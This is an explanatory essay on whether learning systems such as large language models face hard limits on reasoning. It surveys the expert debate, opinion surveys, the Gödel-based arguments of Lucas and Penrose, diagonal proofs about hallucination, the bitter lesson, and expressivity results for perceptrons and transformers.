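# Are there hard limits on how well learning systems can reason?

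## What the two sides claim

A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from adjusting internal numbers to data or feedback, rather than from hand-written rules. Most AI systems now in wide use are learning systems. Researchers disagree about how well these systems can reason. Reasoning here means reaching a conclusion through steps that each depend on earlier ones, including on problems the system has not met before. Some researchers see no barrier in principle to learning systems doing any reasoning people can do. Others believe there is a hard limit, meaning an ability that more data, computing power or training of the same kind would never supply.

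In her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao presents the dispute as a quarrel between Geoffrey Hinton and Gary Marcus. Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. According to Hao, Hinton and his former student Ilya Sutskever attributed deep learning's flaws to imperfect network designs and too little data and computing power, while Marcus thought the flaws were inherent to the approach. Marcus quotes her account at length in his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*.

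Hao quotes Hinton as telling her in 2020 that deep learning "is going to be able to do everything". In the original interview, MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he added in the same sentence that "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" would have to come first. He said the field particularly needed them in reasoning, and he also wanted a massive increase in scale. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, he said, while GPT-3, then one of the largest language systems, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, which he called a thousand times smaller (the ratio is nearer 570). Hao's paraphrase mentions "even better neural networks", so she has not misrepresented him, but the short quotation on its own makes his claim sound bolder than it was.

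### The machinery in dispute

A spam filter is a simple example of learning from data. A programmer could write a rule that discards any message containing the word "lottery". A learning filter instead starts with an arbitrary number for every word, adds up the numbers for the words in each message, and predicts "spam" when the total is high. Whenever it gets a message wrong, the training program adjusts the numbers for the words in that message slightly up or down. After some thousands of messages, "lottery" has a high number, even though no programmer wrote a rule about it.

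A neural network stacks many sums of this sort. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds the products and passes on a signal that depends on the total. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a parameter of 1 for both. If it switches on only when the total is above 1.5, it computes "and", since both inputs have to be 1. If the threshold is 0.5, it computes "or". A large network has billions of parameters, and training sets them all.

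Most current language systems use the transformer, a network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. It turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates each word's list using information from other words' lists. In "the river had burst its bank", the numbers for "bank" shift towards the sense of a riverside because "river" came earlier. Hinton cited the transformer as his example of a conceptual breakthrough and said the field would need a bunch more like it.

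A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, usually a transformer, that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Given "The capital of France is", it should assign a high probability to "Paris". Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

Many LLMs now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, read both steps back as part of its input, and add the results to get 408. Without the written steps, it would have to begin its answer after a single pass through its layers.

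Developers can train a model to produce good chains of reasoning without writing any themselves. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic check called a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. For 3x + 5 = 20, the verifier only has to substitute the answer for x. Attempts that end with x = 5 pass, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in those attempts more likely.

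A harness is the software around a model that carries its notes, memory and tool use from one step to the next. If a model writes a program with a bug, for example, the harness can run the program, put the error message into the model's next input and have the model try again. A model that fails a task alone may succeed inside a harness, even if its parameters don't change. People disagree about what such a success proves. Marcus counts conventional software as symbol manipulation, the rival tradition to neural networks, so he considers a model that relies on it already a hybrid of the two.

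### Five strengths of "cannot"

When someone says that machines cannot reason, they may mean any of at least five things.

1. No computer can. Some human reasoning is beyond every program, whether a person wrote the program or training produced it.
2. No learner can in feasible time. A program with the ability exists, but finding it from examples or feedback would take more data or computing than anyone could ever muster. Secret codes work on this principle: the key exists, and an eavesdropper with a pile of coded messages still has no practical way to find it.
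3. This architecture cannot. A network of a given design, such as a transformer that has to answer in one pass, could not do the task even if somebody set every parameter ideally.
4. This training method cannot. Good parameter values exist for the design, but a particular kind of training, such as predicting the next word, never arrives at them.
5. Today's models do not. The systems now available fail at the task.

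"Today's models do not" is not a hard limit, because next year's models may succeed. The other four can be hard limits, but they don't form a simple ranking from strong to weak. If no computer can do something, then no learner or architecture can. But a limit on learners doesn't imply a limit on architectures, because a transformer might be able to do a task with parameter values that no feasible training run would find.

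A reliable success also proves more than a failure. When today's models fail at a task, all four stronger claims could still be false. If a trained transformer can reliably do the task, then some computer can, some learner can, that architecture can and that training method can. But success inside a harness does not show that the network could do the task alone, and success with a new training method does not show that the old one could work.

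Debaters often switch between these claims within a paragraph. On the sceptical side, Hao paraphrases Marcus as saying that neural networks would "never, with any amount of data or compute", understand causal relationships. The example given is Tesla's Autopilot, which can log billions of miles and still crash in an unfamiliar situation. Autopilot is one product, and its crashes show that today's models do not cope, but not that all neural networks will always fail. Marcus makes a similar move in his own words. He recalls warning in 2001 that networks without a database-like way of telling individuals from kinds would hallucinate, meaning that they would produce false statements, and that this was "an inevitable downside". He supports this by pointing out that nobody has solved the problem within neural networks a quarter of a century later, which is evidence that the problem is hard but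 does not show that it is inevitable.

Hinton's claim, by contrast, is too broad. "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything" covers every design and training method that might ever be called deep learning, and his comparison with the brain supports much less than that. GPT-3's small size may explain why it fell short, but it does not follow that a network the size of the brain would do better. If the brain works like a neural network in the relevant respects, then some network can reason, which would counter the claim that no computer can. It would still be unclear whether training could find the right parameters in feasible time. Hinton's claim is also hard to refute, because any failure can be attributed to the lack of a future breakthrough.

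### More than two camps

The researchers do not divide into two blocs, although Hao's pairing is a useful way to tell the story. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is strongly committed to learning systems. Yet in early 2025, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Scaling means building bigger models with more data and computing power. LeCun doubts that text can teach a machine how the physical world works, and expects learning systems of a different design to succeed.

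For thirty years Marcus has argued for neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit symbols and rules. He thinks networks learn well but generalise badly, while symbolic programs do the reverse. Hinton, by contrast, told MIT Technology Review that symbols probably exist only in the outside world, and that the brain works on big lists of neural activity. In the same interview, though, he called the symbolic approach "a perfectly reasonable thing to try". According to Marcus, Hinton was harsher at a Stanford workshop in 2015, where he compared belief in symbols to an old mistake about how light travels.

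Much of the optimists' argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, and they also differ on how close it is. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that reaching it might take "one or two more breakthroughs". The gaps he listed, according to Fortune (2026), included learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put himself at "70 to 80% there" in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. In the same article, Marcus objects that scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with size and data, are only empirical observations, like Moore's Law about computer chips, which means the improvement could stop.

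Others, including some philosophers, doubt that any computer could reason as humans do, however it got its program. LeCun and Hassabis would disagree. But LeCun agrees with Marcus that making LLMs bigger will not be enough.

### What researchers say when asked

The survey that sceptics cite most comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. The 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning, and 31% took those on embodied AI (robots and other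 systems that act in the physical world).

That figure does not show how many respondents believe in hard limits on reasoning. AAAI did not ask whether a new learning method could succeed where scaling fails, or whether any ability is permanently beyond learning systems. Its question was not limited to LLMs, and AGI includes much more than reasoning. Both Marcus and someone with Hinton's 2020 views could have honestly answered "very unlikely".

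Another survey question, closer to the two sides' disagreement, asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said half or more, and 38.2% said a quarter or less. That leans towards Marcus, though it is hard to know what "half symbolic" means for an LLM that writes programs and runs them. People can evidently doubt scaling and still think machines could perform at human level, since the same report's chapter on embodied AI finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building embodied agents that perform at that level.

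Journalists have not always kept these claims separate. Fortune presented the result as support for LeCun, which is partly fair, although his remark was about LLMs and the survey question was broader. Live Science's headline, *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, overstates the survey result, because a researcher can think that scaling will not be enough and still expect today's models to be part of whatever works. In another survey from that spring, which Tech Brew (2025) reported, 51% agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The two results are compatible, since "AI research" includes approaches that have not been invented yet.

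The closest 2026 counterpart is a much smaller online survey by the publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Only 3.9%, or about four people, said that nobody could ever build it. The share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 69.6% for superintelligence, a system well beyond the best human experts, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

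The difference between 52.4% and AAAI's 76% doesn't show that opinion is moving, because the questions and the samples are too different. The answers aren't entirely consistent either, since 22.3% said AGI already exists, more than the share who said current methods suffice to build it. The answers also came before 26 October, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are, as Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported.

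A panel of 12 experts convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI revisited scaling in November 2026. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), they concluded that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the largest models cost too much. They expected the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. These limits of supply and money would slow the present method, but they don't show that any kind of reasoning is beyond it.

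It is doubtful how much these opinions can tell us, because small changes in a question's wording change the answers so much. In September 2026, the research group AI Impacts published a survey of 1,580 respondents, who had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date became 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the lack of any track record in predicting AGI. It also cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter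 of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%.

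## Whether any computer could reason as people do

The boldest sceptical claim is that no computer could ever reason as people do. The main argument against it starts from physics. Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the digital computer, had developed most of this argument by 1950.

### The argument from physics

The argument has four premises:

1. People reason, and they do it with their brains.
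2. A brain is a physical system.
3. A computer with enough memory and time can simulate any physical system closely enough to reproduce the behaviour that matters.
4. Brains acquire much of their skill by learning.

If brains do the reasoning and a computer can simulate a brain, some program could reason as people do. Nobody would have to write the whole program by hand if a simpler program could learn the rest.

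Ilya Sutskever gave a one-line version of this argument in a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he called the brain "a biological computer", asked why a digital one couldn't do the same things, and concluded that AI could learn anything that he or anyone in his audience could. But calling the brain a computer assumes the premise about simulation, the one critics attack most. The argument also implies no date, so Sutskever's estimate of three, five or maybe ten years has to rest on something else.

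Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, examined simulation more carefully. A digital computer moves in separate steps, and with enough storage it can imitate any other machine that does so. The nervous system does not work in separate steps, and a slight difference in the size of one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next. Turing replied that the computer need not predict what a particular brain will do. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities. When asked for the value of π, the analyser gives an answer that is slightly off, by an amount no digital computer could predict. But the digital computer can pick 3.14 with probability 0.55, 3.13 with probability 0.15 and so on, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart. Likewise, a program could be as good at proving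 theorems as some mathematician without proving the same ones.

Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate would need fifty years to write it. It seemed quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He had tried teaching one such machine with rewards and punishments, and admitted that the results were modest.

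He also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and two parts of his sketch are still doubtful. GPT-3's parameters, at 16 binary digits each, take up about 2,800 times the storage he estimated would be needed. A newborn's brain may also contain much more mechanism than he hoped. If evolution supplied a large part of human reasoning, a learning program would also need a source for that part.

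The argument's opponents reject different premises. Those who raise the theological objection on Turing's list, that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, deny that brains do the reasoning. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas held that no machine could be a complete model of a mind, so he has to reject at least one of the premises about brains and simulation. In his 2019 talk *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, Penrose accepts that the conscious brain obeys physical laws but denies that computers can simulate all of them. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think the brain is too complex for any adequate mathematical model. Marcus and LeCun could accept all four premises, because they criticize particular designs and training methods.

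Others object that a simulated brain would have no feelings. Turing quotes the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Jefferson may have been right about consciousness, but a machine without feelings could still draw the right conclusion from premises.

### A network that exists and a network that training finds

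Optimists sometimes support the premise about learning with a theorem about neural networks. George Cybenko proved one version in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another in the same year. Take any continuous function f, meaning one without sudden jumps, whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1. Choose any margin of error ε above zero. The universal approximation theorem states that some network with a single layer of N units satisfies

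|f(x) − (a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N))| < ε

for every input x in that range. The a's, w's and b's are the network's parameters, and σ is the rule that turns a unit's total into a signal, for example by rising smoothly from 0 to 1.

The one-input case shows why this works. One unit switches on at 0.3, and a second, with a negative multiplier, cancels it from 0.4 onwards. Together they make a bar between 0.3 and 0.4. Ten such bars of the right heights trace a curve roughly, and a thousand trace it well.

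The bars also illustrate the theorem's limits. With ten divisions for each input, two inputs need 100 bars and a hundred inputs need 10¹⁰⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many functions need far fewer units than that, but the theorem puts no useful limit on N. It also does not cover inputs outside the chosen range. Most importantly, setting the bars to the right heights requires knowing f already, and a training program has only a sample of its values. A similar result shows that transformers with suitable parameters and unlimited written steps can carry out any computation, but it does not show that training can find those parameters from a sample either.

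Turing gave an example of how wide the gap can be between what a network can compute and what it can learn. He wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one. A network with the right parameters could reproduce that program, since there are only finitely many sixteen-figure numbers, yet a learner might see millions of outputs and get no closer to those parameters. Turing didn't prove that the program was this hard to learn, and how often learning is that hard is a question for computational complexity theory. Optimists can fairly reply that human reasoning, unlike a secret code, must be learnable by something that starts out as a child does, since children pick it up from a few years of experience.

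### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

Lucas's argument, if it worked, would defeat the argument from physics whatever was true of learning. It depends on a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system S that can do simple arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "S cannot prove this statement". If S proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is mechanical, and that would contradict G. So if S is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

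Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from there as follows:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has a finite number of starting assumptions and types of operation. Written down, they make up a formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine can never produce G as a truth.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, and is not that machine.
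5. The same goes for any other machine that anybody proposes, so the mind is not a machine.

Adding G to the axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel statement. Lucas also considered a machine that keeps adding each new Gödel statement automatically. This machine still follows a finite rule, so it also corresponds to a system with a statement it can't prove.

Turing had answered an earlier form of this objection in 1950. He wrote that people also get many questions wrong, and that finding a question one machine gets wrong defeats only that machine, since another might answer it easily. Lucas replied that he wasn't claiming people were superior to machines. A mechanist has to say that a person is some definite machine, so Lucas needed to find only one difference between the person and whichever machine the mechanist named. That is a good reply to Turing's point as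 Turing put it.

Lucas's argument doesn't deal with consistency. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that S is consistent. People may have good grounds for thinking so when S is a simple system. But if S describes everything a person can do in mathematics, the person has to know that their own mathematical reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas in conversation before the paper appeared, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*.

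Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, which people give up when they notice them. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything, which people don't do. But a contradiction can go unnoticed for years. Gottlob Frege built a system of logic on axioms that seemed evident to him but contradicted each other. He did not assert everything as a result, and he learned of the contradiction only when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902.

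The philosopher Paul Benacerraf offered mechanists another reply. People might be machines too complicated for anyone to write down the corresponding system, so nobody could construct the statement that is supposed to show they are not machines. Lucas thought that other mathematicians and computers could help construct it. Perhaps they could in principle, but nobody has come close to writing down a person's mathematical ability as a list of axioms.

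Penrose tried to repair the argument in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. Suppose that a system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that statement, even though F′ captures everything I can conclude if I am F. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

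The contradiction depends on assuming both that F captures my reasoning and that I know my reasoning is sound. Penrose rejects the first assumption. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the second, arguing that it leads to a contradiction even without the first. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Penrose replied that only "unassailable" truths count, and that mathematicians can correct their mistakes. But for eleven years mathematicians had no way to tell that Kempe's proof fell short of that standard.

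If the Gödel argument fails, Penrose's case rests almost entirely on his physics. He proposes that certain quantum events in the brain happen in a way that can't be computed. This is an empirical hypothesis, and he says experiments should be able to detect the events. No known experiment has found a physical process that computes what a computer can't.

In November 2026, Artemov (2026) raised a new objection in *Provability of Consistency*, arguing that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove its own consistency. His method takes any given derivation and constructs a proof that this derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1. A single finite proof inside Peano arithmetic then shows that the method always works. Gödel's theorem rules out a different proof, that of a single formula stating that *no* number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1. Artemov argues that this formula is stronger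 than consistency because it also covers "non-standard" numbers that encode no real derivation.

He concludes that this dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument, but that conclusion is too strong. He grants that the machine still can't prove the formula, and Lucas needs only one truth that the machine can't prove. He also describes a trivial method with the same formal property, which even an inconsistent system could use. Counting his own method as a real proof of consistency therefore depends partly on an informal judgement about what the method means. Still, he has weakened the popular idea that a machine can't establish its own consistency.

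Lucas's argument applies even less to learning systems, because his machine never asserts a contradiction and an LLM quite often does. Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a fallible system from correctly asserting G. Lucas anticipated a similar objection, based on the logician Hartley Rogers's suggestion of a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they cause trouble. He answered that the machine's rules for adopting statements would make up another formal system, to which his argument would also apply. But the theorem in its ordinary form requires a consistent set of statements that some program could list. The statements that such a machine *ever* adopts may contradict each other, and there may be no program that could list the ones it keeps for good.

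Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a lecture in 1951. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are absolutely unsolvable mathematical problems. Lucas thinks Gödel didn't believe such problems exist. That may be so, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

### Proofs that every model must hallucinate

A newer group of theorems applies an older trick to LLMs. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu and colleagues use the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Number all the models in some class and all the questions anyone could type. Then write an answer key that disagrees with model 0 on question 0, with model 1 on question 1, and so on:

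| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | yes | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Answer key | no | yes | no |

In the technical sense used here, a model hallucinates when its output differs from the key, and every model in the list does so at least once. If answers can be any text, the key for each question can differ from the answers of every model numbered up to that question. For example, the key for question 10 can differ from the answers of models 0 through 10. Every model is then wrong infinitely often. Size and training make no difference, because a larger or further trained model is also in the list.

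How much this proves depends on which models are in the list. Suppose the list contains every program that runs within certain time limits, and a computer can generate it. Then a computer can also produce the answer key. For question 10, it finds model 10, runs it on the question and changes the answer. A program that does this for every question gets them all right but isn't in the list, so the argument shows a limit on that class of models, not on computers in general.

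*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a descendant of that work, goes wrong at this point. Its proof puts all computable LLMs into one computable list and claims that the answer key is computable too. But if any computable function counts as a possible model, a program that produced the key would be on the list, and would have to give answers that differ from its own. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) has a sounder version, which proves that there is a single standard of acceptable answers that every computable model fails infinitely often. No program can meet that standard, so the result is a limit on all computers.

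This argument is no evidence that people do better. If the rows of the table are everyone who has ever lived, the same trick produces a key on which each of them gets at least one answer wrong. The trick requires only that people can be numbered, not that they work like computers. Wang, Shi and colleagues give a more concrete example in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), where an LLM is asked for a grammatical sentence that it can't generate. A person asked to say a sentence they can't say will fail too. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made the same kind of argument against Lucas in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula."

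Some of the newer work in this tradition doesn't try to set people apart. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) draws on Gödel to derive limits on AI, but disclaims any aim of separating AI from human reasoning. Buono's *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) is more ambitious and less careful. He argues that no finite system, AI included, can come up with the theorem that states its own limits. But Peano arithmetic can prove that if it is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel statement. Buono's draft also assumes that a program can always decide whether a system proves a given statement. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that this is false for systems as expressive as these.

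It is also hard to see why anyone would need the answers in a diagonal key, which is made only to disagree with a list of models. And a model can fail on infinitely many questions without failing often. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, but hardly anyone will ask one.

Turing showed that no program can take an arbitrary machine's description and always determine correctly whether that machine will ever output "yes". It follows that no program can find every bug in every other program, a limit that affects software engineers. But the theorem only rules out a single method for answering all such questions, so any particular question may still be answerable.

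The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out, is a good example. A short program could search for a counterexample and stop only if it found one. No single method can always determine whether a program will stop, and for 167 years nobody knew whether this one would. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, so the program would never stop. The proof is about 17 million lines long in the proof checker Lean, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers the next day and that every step was valid.

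### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith would give little weight to proofs in mathematics, because their argument is about less orderly matters. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) starts from the idea that human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the brain and body in constant exchange with their surroundings. They call a system complex when its many parts change how they interact, its behavior depends on its history and context, and it never settles into a stable pattern that a sample could reveal. Physicists can write equations for the solar system that stay accurate for centuries, but nobody has such equations for a conversation, where one remark can change what all the later ones mean.

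They also argue that everything that runs on a computer is some sort of mathematical model. A machine-learning model works well only if the future resembles its training data in the relevant ways, and with complex systems it often won't. They conclude that no computer can do what human intelligence does and, among other things, that machines will not master human language.

They are right that nobody can forecast a particular person's thoughts, and that learning from a sample is risky when the world keeps changing. But their argument also requires that a machine can't *behave* intelligently without an accurate model of the system that produces human intelligence. Turing countered this claim seventy years earlier, when he remarked that a machine can give the right sort of answer without predicting the answer the differential analyser would give. Training a machine doesn't require equations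 of the brain either. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, as the people who train LLMs have turned out to be.

The book came out a few months before ChatGPT. LLMs have since held billions of unscripted conversations, which counts against the prediction about language, although Landgrebe and Smith can reply that producing fluent text is not the same as mastering language. Their worry about a changing world has held up better. After the Riemann proof, Understanding AI raised a similar doubt, suggesting that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that such a model might still struggle to plan a wedding. That would be a serious weakness in today's models. To show that all computers must share it, Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain how people cope with a changing world and why no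 program could cope in the same way.

### The bitter lesson

Most people who build learning systems rely on the record of the past few decades rather than on arguments from physics. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, summed up that record in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps for a while, but then general methods that can use more and more computing power, such as search and learning, overtake these programs.

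He took his examples from four fields. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go some twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. The lesson is bitter because researchers had put so much of their own insight into the programs that lost.

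This is good evidence that a researcher who bets on hand-built knowledge against a general method will probably lose in the end. It is much weaker evidence that general methods will reach every human ability. In all four fields, the general methods were competing with hand-built programs, and it was usually clear what counted as a right answer or a win. The lesson also depends on computing getting steadily cheaper, and the winning methods still relied on some human insight. Within a week of the essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that people had designed the structure of the networks that won in vision, including the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture. The Riemann proof is a mixed case too, because the checker that confirmed it is a program of strict logical rules that people wrote.

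Turing warned about inductions of this kind when sceptics made them. People had seen thousands of machines, all clumsy and made for one purpose, and concluded that machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English. The same warning applies to someone who has seen search and learning succeed in four fields and concludes that they must succeed in all the others.

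Sutton himself does not think the lesson favours LLMs. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that they learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent system should learn to predict what will happen. He thought they had no real goal, and so no standard for judging one action better than another. They also don't keep learning from experience while in use. In his view, anyone who understood how a squirrel learns would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

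Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards answers part of this complaint, because it gives the model a goal and feedback on whether it succeeded. But the model has usually been trained first on a huge amount of human writing, and in most products its parameters stay fixed after release. Sutton regards relying on human text as another way of building in human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, which he would count as another instance of the bitter lesson.

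## What a transformer can compute

Sutton objects to how LLMs learn. Other sceptics object to the transformer itself, arguing that it couldn't do certain tasks even with ideal parameters. A design's expressivity is what it could do with ideal parameters. Unlike most of this dispute, expressivity can be studied by proving theorems, which people have done since the 1960s.

### Perceptrons and parity

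The most famous early results are in *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. The perceptron was a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced about a decade earlier. In the version Minsky and Papert studied, each detector in a set takes some of the inputs and produces a 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each detector's result by a parameter, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold.

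Minsky and Papert's main test case was parity, which means determining whether the number of ones in a string of ones and zeros is odd. It is odd for 1011, which has three ones, and even for 1001, which has two. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) showed that a perceptron can compute the parity of n inputs only if at least one detector receives all n.

The case of two inputs takes only a few lines. Suppose each detector passes on a single input, so that the total is αx₁ + βx₂, and the threshold is θ. Parity then requires four things:

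- With inputs 0 and 0 the answer is no, so 0 ≤ θ.
- With inputs 1 and 0 it is yes, so α > θ.
- With inputs 0 and 1 it is yes, so β > θ.
- With inputs 1 and 1 it is no, so α + β ≤ θ.

Adding α > θ to β > θ gives α + β > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ. Therefore α + β > θ, which contradicts the last requirement, so no choice of parameters works.

For longer inputs, the proof relies on symmetry. Parity depends only on the number of ones, not their positions. So if some perceptron computes parity, averaging its parameters over every reordering of the inputs gives another perceptron that also computes parity and whose total depends only on m, the number of ones. If no detector receives more than k inputs, this total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k, so it can cross the threshold at most k times. But the total has to be too low when m is even and high enough when m is odd.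 It therefore crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n, the number of inputs, so k has to be at least n.

Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output lets a network tell whether the number of 1s in its input is odd or even. David Rumelhart and colleagues described such a network in 1986, and *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) sets it out in detail. The first unit in the added layer switches on if the input contains at least one 1, the second if it contains at least two, and so on. The output unit adds the signals from the odd-numbered units and subtracts those from the even-numbered ones. Three 1s give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd, and two 1s give 1 − 1 = 0, which means even. Rumelhart's group also found that a network could learn this task from random starting parameters.

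Every unit in Rumelhart's middle layer receives all the inputs, so the network doesn't contradict the theorem. A network with more layers doesn't need a unit that receives all the inputs. It can compute the parity of each pair of inputs, then of each pair of results, and so on, which takes three rounds for eight inputs.

Many people blame Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* for the decline of neural-network research in the 1970s. Its theorems were correct, but they covered a restricted kind of machine, and readers drew conclusions about networks in general. Minsky and Papert encouraged this. In a 1971 report they admitted that almost nothing was known about machines with an extra layer of perceptron units, but wrongly believed that such machines could do little more than a simple perceptron.

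If some parameter values let a perceptron compute a function, its training procedure is certain to find such values, as Minsky and Papert noted in 1967. Working out what a perceptron can compute therefore also shows what it can learn. Later networks, including transformers, lack this guarantee, so training may fail to find suitable parameter values even when they exist.

### Why a single pass is shallow

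A transformer can draw on its whole input in every layer, so the theorem about local detectors doesn't apply to it. Its limit comes from its fixed number of layers. Each layer works only from the results of the layer below, so a calculation whose steps each depend on the previous one has to be spread over successive layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer input adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers.

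The designers of the transformer let the computer process all the words within a layer at the same time because this makes training fast on chips built for parallel work. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) speculate in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits on what it can compute. They add that the restriction might even help learning by leaving fewer possibilities to search.

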